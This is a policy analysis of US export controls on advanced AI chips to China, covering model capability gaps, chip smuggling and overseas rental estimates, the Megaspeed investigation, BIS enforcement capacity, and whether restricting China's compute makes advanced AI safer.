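Huawei's chips also perform worse in practice than on paper, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, DeepSeek is now trying again with its next flagship model, V5. If it succeeds, that would be the best evidence so far that Chinese hardware can train a frontier model.

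### What do Chinese developers say?

A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei's customers have been much more pessimistic, especially since the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule could make a future model take longer to develop. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes him as saying, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres and that its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years.

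Executives sometimes blame outside events for delays with other causes, but lenders and suppliers have also reacted. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

The chip shortage affects some companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and will be first in line for Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have neither advantage. They also make no profit, so they have to keep releasing new models to raise money.

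### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months on most measures. Epoch AI found that the best open models, whose developers publish the weights, were about three months behind the best closed ones up to October 2025 and about four months behind since January 2026. Many of the leading open models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese models, but it tested them only on cyber tasks. The Institute for Progress puts the overall lag at 6.5 months.

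The best-known figure makes the gap look smaller. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from ratings on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview 1,464. The percentage means very little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any change in the models. The 39-point difference is more informative, because it implies that users can be expected to prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

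Arena ratings also reflect what ordinary users notice, and many of their questions are too easy to separate the best models. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July 2026, found it well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, even as commentators kept saying that China was catching up.

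### Why is the gap in models so much smaller than the gap in compute?

The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much compute for training as Chinese ones. It calculates that this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relation between compute and scores on Epoch's index of model capabilities. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months if all four had the same effect. Halving China's training compute would then delay its models by only about three months.

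The actual lag is only half of the 13 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. A Chinese company can use this to get some of the results of an American training run without paying for the run. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale, and the Chinese government rejects the accusation. Because the institute attributes the entire difference to distillation, any error in its 13-month estimate would also distort its estimate of distillation's effect.

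Some of that remainder probably has other causes. Researchers publish many of their methods and move between companies and countries, so a developer a few months behind can skip the experiments that failed. Chinese companies have also become good at saving compute, partly because they had to.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which surprised many Americans in early 2025, are the usual example of this efficiency. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that DeepSeek trained them on H800s, which complied with the 2022 rule but were as fast as H100s at arithmetic. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s. DeepSeek's success therefore showed that the first version of the controls was weak, but it is poor evidence about the stricter rules that followed. Some of the newest Chinese models may not be a fair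 test of those rules either. According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

Benchmark scores also don't reflect the compute a company needs to serve its users. A developer can run a benchmark on a few servers but needs many thousands of chips to answer millions of people every day. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* describes how Moonshot paused new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity. A country can therefore have models almost as good as its rival's but be able to use them much less.

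### Has China made less use of AI?

Little public evidence shows whether the controls have held back the Chinese armed forces. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists purchases of restricted Nvidia chips by Chinese institutions with ties to the state or the defence industry. A state-owned research institute awarded a contract for four A100s, and Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards. These documents show that such institutions still want American chips and expect to get them.

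The numbers are tiny, however, and the stated purposes were civilian: a communications platform and the remote control of a container terminal. A military project that needs a dozen chips will probably get them under almost any system of controls. Limits on China's total compute matter more for uses that need a lot of it, such as training a frontier model or running thousands of AI agents at once.

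The 2022 rule also restricted chips for supercomputers. Nuclear weapons research, one of the uses Buchanan named, depends on them. Yet a Chinese machine, LineShine, tops the November 2026 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The list ranks machines by their speed at the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use in simulations. LineShine's rank is therefore weak evidence about China's AI, but it suggests that the controls have not kept China from large-scale scientific computing.

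The economic evidence is mixed. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the November restrictions had had a minimal effect on firms that build AI into their products. He said few of them train their own models, and those that do don't need the best chips. But Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms take in only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage of chips to serve customers could explain part of that gap, but so could low prices and giving models away. Open models also let a Chinese developer reach users without any chips of its own, since an American business can download the model and run it on American hardware.

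### What would have happened without the controls?

Nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed if the country had been free to buy American chips since 2022. The size of today's gap doesn't measure the controls' effect either, because at least two other causes have contributed to it.

American companies spend much more than Chinese ones. Goldman Sachs projected that the five largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, while China's four main ones would invest about $102 billion. At that level of spending, Chinese companies would have bought far fewer chips than American ones even with free access to them. But spending also depends on the controls, since Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that suppliers aren't allowed to sell them. In testimony to a House committee, Chan names limited access to both compute and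 capital as reasons China has concentrated on efficient models and on putting AI to use.

The Chinese government has also kept American chips out. The United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, and China then restricted imports. In January 2026, as BIS moved to allow H200 exports, Chinese customs officers were told to block the chip. The US Commerce Secretary confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. So for much of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the US government to stop legal imports of the H200.

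H200 sales to China would matter a great deal if both Washington and Beijing allowed them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is the clearest sign that controlling chip sales can affect China's compute, although the three million figure is an assumption and nobody knows how many chips Beijing would have let in.

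Studies of individual companies could in principle separate the effect of the controls from these other influences, but few exist. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites one, covering thirty semiconductor companies, that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. However, research spending and patents measure effort more than success. A chip company that loses access to foreign tools may spend more on research because it is in trouble, and patents do not show how many working chips a factory produces. China was also increasing its subsidies to the industry in the same years.

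The November 2026 rule offers a better test than most earlier changes because it came suddenly and affected companies differently. If compute matters as much as policymakers assume, the smaller Chinese developers should fall further behind Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have stockpiles, in 2027. But American developers are also making distillation harder, and the smaller companies may depend on it more, so the rule may not be the only cause of a wider gap.

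### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls have given China the chip industry they were supposed to hold back. In *Two Can Play at That Game*, Jordamøn (2026) argues that the United States tightened, relaxed and again tightened the rules, which taught Chinese planners that they could never rely on American chips. China launched its third national semiconductor fund in May 2024 with $47.5 billion. Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers. By the time the United States offered the H200, Beijing had already committed to replacing it.

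The usual reply is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) notes that the government has made the industry a top priority and invested heavily in it for many years. The first national semiconductor fund dates from 2014 and had about 140 billion yuan. In 2015, the government made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan. The second fund, with about 200 billion yuan, followed in October 2019. The third, set up after the controls, had 344 billion yuan, a steeper increase than the previous one.

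These dates only partly support the reply. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, five months before the second fund, so only the 2014 and 2015 policies clearly came before the American campaign against Chinese technology companies. Those policies show that China would have subsidised chipmaking anyway, but not how much.

The controls probably had more effect on demand for Chinese chips. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips when they could get them, and subsidies to chip factories had not changed that. Developers now place large orders with Huawei, which expects revenue of about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the AI chips sold in China in 2026, up from 45% in 2025. In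 December 2025, it had forecast about half for 2026.

The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing would have reserved much of this market for Huawei anyway, by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 fits that view, but it also fits Jordamøn's, because without the controls Beijing might have had less reason to turn the chips away.

China could also be short of chips even if its own companies supplied most of its market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* puts total sales in China for 2025 at about 4 million AI chips, of which Chinese companies made about 1.6 million. TrendForce expects Chinese shipments of high-end chips to grow by at least 83% in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese-made AI chips grew by 83%, they would reach about 3 million. If that were 90% of the market,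 total sales would fall to roughly 3.3 million, and a larger share of the chips sold would be the weaker Chinese ones.

The critics' case is therefore stronger on customers than on production. The controls on tools and memory still limit what SMIC and CXMT can make, and more orders for Huawei do not remove those limits. But the orders can improve Huawei's software. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading developers used it for years and reported its faults. Chinese developers now have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei, and Epoch thinks this could improve its chips' practical performance faster than their specifications suggest. If that happens, those developers will have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if both governments one day allow it.

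## Can the chip controls be enforced?

The controls work fairly well against open sales to Chinese companies, but much less well against smuggling and overseas chip rentals. By the best estimates, smugglers had moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies were renting about a million more in other countries by late 2026. The November 2026 rule gave BIS a way to act against the rentals. But BIS is a small agency, and the administration has held it back more than once to protect trade talks with Beijing.

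### How many chips do smugglers move?

A smuggler needs a buyer who can pass the seller's checks. Typically, a company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers for what it says is its own data centre and hands them to brokers, who ship them to China. In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro directed $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that had no room for most of them. They allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Reselling these chips is legal in China, so the brokers can advertise them there.

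Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

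The second method starts from the Chinese grey market. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000. Combining the two methods, Epoch estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the compute inside China.

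Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk based its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents on that figure, and Epoch took part of its grey-market method from the same work. All three rely heavily on a few newspaper investigations.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the two largest alleged smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. The gap isn't proof of smuggling, since countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, but it is about what one would expect if Malaysia were a main smuggling route.

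Some smuggling is much smaller in scale. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts and through companies without the usual credentials.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, directly contradicted him. Huang's argument about weight fits Nvidia's largest systems better than the eight-chip servers that make up much of the trade, because a few people can lift one of those servers.

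### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

Until November 2026, most lawyers thought US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Singh reports an Institute for Progress forecast that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews gives the underlying figures as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. The institute published them while urging Washington to restrict rentals, so the 2027 figure is best read as a forecast of what would have happened without the new rule. According to Hindustan Times, the institute attributes another fifth of China's supply to smuggling. By the institute's count, rentals and smuggling together provide more than two-fifths of China's compute.

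ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the rented share of the chips China can use is about a fifth in November 2026, down from ChinaTalk's April estimate of more than a third. The estimate changed because of a new estimation model, and such a large revision shows how little anyone knows about the real share. Among clusters big enough to train frontier models, ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of what China can use, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

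*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies had reported. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that do not rent them out, and chips that American frontier developers use. She thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound, but cloud companies do not publish it or, as far as she knows, give it to the government.

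Rentals should still be easier to police than smuggling, because they are concentrated in a few large buildings that inspectors can visit. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants. But small or disguised rentals would not appear in Epoch's data, and the new rule gives Chinese customers a reason to prefer them.

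ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the rule will have delayed China's largest clusters by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute it stops. How much it stops depends on the share of rentals it covers, the share BIS licenses anyway and the share that evades it. If the rule covered 95% of rentals, BIS licensed a fifth of those and a quarter of the rest evaded it, it would stop 57% (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75), for a delay of about six months. With the same coverage, if BIS licensed half and half of the rest evaded the rule, it would stop 24%, for a delay of under three months.

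### Is BIS big enough for the job?

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. The servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme cost more than ten times either amount. BIS had fewer than 600 staff in 2024, and they also enforced controls on goods such as machine tools and aircraft parts. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered both South-East Asia and Australia. One company in that region, Megaspeed, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025.

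ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects the November rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year. That is a small number for an agency that handles tens of thousands, but an official may have to find out who owns a data centre's customers, and what they run on the chips, before deciding each one. ChinaTalk also notes that licensing has become much slower in recent years. The rule's first deadline, for operators that already have Chinese customers, is 17 February 2027.

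Licensing delays hurt only the companies that apply for licences. Because exporters have to wait until BIS answers, delays can make the controls stricter than officials intended. ByteDance and Alibaba sought licences for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without action. That is about as much compute as China's entire rented supply, so the licensing system kept many chips from Chinese companies. Stopping smuggling, by contrast, requires investigators, cooperation from local police, and a decision to act on what the investigators find.

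### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, tested each of these. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business with state investors, created Megaspeed as an offshore unit in 2023. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's best chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Sending the chips to China would have been illegal, but serving Chinese customers remotely from those data centres was not necessarily so.

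Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing what it called "suspicious activity". That September, American officials visited a Malaysian data centre that Megaspeed's subsidiary used and found some of the chips still in boxes. They suspected that chips were going to China but had no proof. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the government's account of what followed. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean authorities inspected the company's premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

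The main evidence against Megaspeed is that it reportedly imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Bloomberg reported imports of at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Storage or shipping delays could explain part of the difference. The roughly 50,000 missing chips, mostly from the newer Blackwell generation, account for about 40% of all the alleged diversion that Epoch counted, so a large share of the evidence on smuggling depends on this one unproven case.

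Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that the chips had gone to China. Some US officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China calls groundless. The attorney general has said investigators have not reached a conclusion.

The departments disagreed about whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen", according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that warnings to Commerce had begun in the autumn of 2025. The government can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy,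 which is a much lower standard than prosecutors must meet for a conviction, although Commerce could argue that it did not want to disturb a criminal case.

In November 2026, new press reports about Nvidia and Megaspeed turned the dispute into a public scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November at President Trump's urging. The same day, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list. These were its first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

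BIS therefore spotted Megaspeed early, and Nvidia cut it off a month after receiving questions. The government restricted it 17 months after Nvidia did. The delay may have done little harm, because Megaspeed had reportedly stopped placing new orders by October 2025. But a no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it, while an Entity List entry applies to every seller, and Megaspeed had also bought from Aivres, the American arm of a Chinese server maker.

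### What could close the leaks?

Customer checks are further along than the other remedies. In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) objected that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify who their customers were. Under the November rule, BIS expects chip sellers to keep records of a data centre's checks on who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

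Such checks only work if ownership records show who actually owns a company. Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed and concluded that it was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders, so by Nvidia's account it would have passed. An analyst quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan instead. The exemption for recommender systems is another weak point. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance, whose business depends on such systems.

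Data centres inside the United States are a separate gap in the controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few ways to control who rents them. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this point. For now, Chinese companies can apparently rent chips in US data centres, such as those in Virginia, even though renting them in Johor, Malaysia, has become difficult.

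Location verification is aimed at smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply time t sets a limit on the distance d:

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 900 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up.

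A check like this could have largely settled the question of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It would not recover a chip that has stopped responding, and a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine respond in its place. It does not help with rentals, because a rented chip is where it is supposed to be. It may also deter legitimate buyers. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking features in the H20, but Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The Chip Security Act would require location verification on exported advanced chips.

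Whistleblower rewards would make it easier to find schemes that leave few traces. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. Smuggling on the scale that prosecutors allege at Supermicro involves salespeople, brokers and warehouse staff, any of whom might report it. Rewards are most promising where an American company is involved and can pay a fine. A shell company in Malaysia can close, leaving no fine to share. BIS would also need staff to follow up on the tips.

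Congressional review addresses the separate worry that the administration will license too many exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to review proposed licences for advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews large arms sales. But a resolution to block a licence would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution. Review would also not affect smuggling, because smugglers don't apply for licences.

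None of these proposals is law. The Remote Access Security Act, which would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority over rentals, has come closest. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill authorises no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Congress.wiki, and WilmerHale still described it as proposed on 18 November. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

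### Enforcement and the trade talks

More staff would not have put Megaspeed on the Entity List sooner, because according to Bessent, four other parts of the government already supported the listing. The Korea Times reports that the administration has also held back from listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The administration also suspended the rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that Bessent announced the suspension as part of trade negotiations, and that it applied worldwide, not just to China.

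One argument for restraint is that China can retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. It suspended new controls on them as part of the same truce. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may also have chosen not to restrict rentals because they let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American cloud companies and could be cut off later. The last reason has some merit, since the United States can threaten to end a rental but can't cut off access to a chip already in China. That threat is less useful, however, if Chinese companies expect Washington to give it up in negotiations.

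Political pressure can also push the other way. BIS published the remote-access rule on the day President Trump began a trip to China to meet President Xi, while his Commerce Department was facing criticism over Megaspeed. A week later Trump was pressing Nvidia to take Huang back, which is one reason ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule.

Officials who adopt a control early therefore rely on their successors to keep enforcing and updating it. BIS left the rental gap open for three years after it tightened the chip rules in October 2023, and in that time investors built data centres in Johor and Chinese developers came to depend on them. Closing the gap in 2023 would have disrupted little business, but Malaysia and the data centres' owners now have a lot to lose and good reason to lobby for exemptions.

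Congress can limit this discretion. Senator Pete Ricketts's MEGA Act, introduced before the listing, would have restricted Megaspeed immediately and given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list it. A deadline like this helps once a company is notorious, but BIS still needs enough investigators to find companies that haven't yet drawn attention.

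## Does restricting a rival's chips make the arrival of advanced AI safer?

Even if BIS could enforce every rule, slower Chinese AI would not by itself make advanced AI safer. The United States would also have to use the extra time well, and the benefit would have to outweigh the rivalry and retaliation that the controls provoke. So far the controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by some months, but nobody has shown that the United States used that time to make AI safer rather than to build it faster. The controls haven't stopped Washington and Beijing from talking about AI, though the two governments have agreed on very little.

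### The case for restriction

People who favour the controls on safety grounds usually rely on four claims:

1. With fewer chips, Chinese developers take longer to match American models.
2. American developers can therefore slow down without losing their lead.
3. They and the US government will use this time to make AI safer and to prepare society for it.
4. In the meantime, fewer governments have AI that could help them build weapons or attack computer networks.

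Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly argued for the controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after DeepSeek had come close to some American models at lower cost, he called them "even more existentially important" than before. His main concern there was who would lead. He came closer to the claim about safety in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, where he argued that autocracies would fall behind without chips and democracies could use that buffer to build AI more carefully. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he worries that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology, which is another reason to want more time. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny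 adversaries access to them.

His company, Anthropic, takes the same position. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* starts from the view that democracies must lead in AI, and describes the present task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the first chip controls with Buchanan and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls, much as Nvidia would gain from looser ones.

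In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that governments should track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. But they warn against using a lead in AI to seek dominance. They expect that the United States and its rivals would each sabotage a project that was about to give the other side dominance, a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If they are right, a bigger lead makes the world safer only up to a point, because a lead large enough to be decisive could also provoke an attack.

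The claim that restricting chips will leave fewer governments with dangerous AI is also weaker than it looks, because a government with few chips of its own can download an open model and run it. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers delays what everyone else can download, but probably by months rather than years.

### Would the United States spend its lead on safety?

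Buchanan's remark that an unused lead earns "zero points" does not specify how the United States should use the time. In the same interview with ChinaTalk, he compared AI to the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans learned to use better before the Second. He fears that American companies will invent the technology while another country's armed forces work out how to use it. ChinaTalk's summary describes the lead in compute as buying "time, not safety", and lists energy, enforcement and government adoption of AI as the things to build. None of these makes an AI system safer, and fast military adoption could well make one more dangerous. People who agree that the United States must use its lead may therefore still want to use it for very different purposes.

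The clearest evidence that a developer had used its lead to improve safety would be that it held back a model because it wasn't safe enough, and could show that it would have released the model if Chinese rivals had been closer. A pause after an accident would be weaker evidence, since a company might pause then regardless of its lead. If developers published the share of their compute that goes to safety research, outsiders could also check whether that share rises as the lead grows. A government could provide similar evidence by adopting a law or an inspection regime that it had earlier rejected as too slow for a close race.

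Nobody appears to have measured any of this, but the indirect evidence mostly points to faster development. METR found this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Its safety research may have sped up too, but Anthropic, which has made the most prominent case for a buffer, isn't visibly using one to slow down.

President Trump treats keeping the American lead in AI as a reason to avoid caution, although the lead was supposed to make caution possible. He said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By that logic, no lead would ever be large enough to allow more caution.

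Competition among American companies also makes it hard for them to use a lead over China to slow down. If OpenAI waits six months, Anthropic or Google can overtake it, however far behind DeepSeek is. They can do so only if they slow down together or the government makes them, and chip controls do not bring about either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies, which the United States does not have.

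The controls could still be useful later. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development "with urgency". Opponents of a pause usually reply that China would overtake the United States, and a longer American lead weakens that reply. This is a reasonable argument for having the controls before there is support for a slowdown, but it justifies them on safety grounds only if that support eventually comes.

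### Would it be safer to keep China dependent on American chips?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI in 2025, have argued that the United States gains more influence by selling chips to China than by refusing. They say Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's hardware and software need American suppliers, and that if the United States cuts them off, Huawei gets their money and their help in improving its products.

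The argument for selling advanced AI chips to China quickly became respectable in Washington. According to Phenomenal World (2025), no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025. By December, Trump had approved sales of the H200 to China.

Dependence gives the United States leverage only if China buys the chips and does not use the time to develop its own. That seems unlikely. Treasury Secretary Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's better Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. Chinese companies might want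 Blackwell chips more than the H200, but Huawei's chips will also have improved by then.

The leverage is also slow, because chips that Nvidia has already delivered keep working after a cut-off. The threat therefore applies mainly to future growth, and a country that uses it gives its customer a reason to buy elsewhere. China has this problem with the critical minerals it sells to the United States, where officials now urge the world's major economies to find other suppliers.

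Selling Nvidia chips to China would make Chinese computing power easier to track, though advocates of selling seldom mention this. Nvidia knows how many chips it sells and to whom, while outsiders have to estimate Huawei's output from its memory supplies. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit the training of AI models, American inspectors could more easily account for Chinese data centres full of Nvidia chips than for those full of Huawei chips.

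### Who pays for the controls?

Chip companies say that lost sales leave them less money for research. This objection is serious when a company can't sell its chips elsewhere, but weaker when factory capacity is the bottleneck, because other customers will buy the chips that China would have bought. The January 2026 rule suggests that capacity is the bottleneck, since it requires exporters to show that H200 sales to China won't take factory capacity from American users.

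Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, pointed out that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the first controls. The increase is evidence that the controls did not at first starve toolmakers of revenue, and stronger evidence that they did not keep China from buying tools. Buchanan said the more aggressive option would have been a blanket ban on tools for China under the foreign direct product rule, instead of negotiations with the Dutch and Japanese. Under a ban, toolmakers would have lost far more revenue, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would have had less say.

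Chip restrictions also hurt countries that had no part in the dispute. On 17 November 2026, the day after the remote-access rule was announced, two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each lost nearly 20% of their market value. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown* reports that Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion) of investment related to data centres since 2021, and that Thailand had attracted around $22.6 billion by February 2026. Singapore began talks with American officials to keep legitimate companies supplied.

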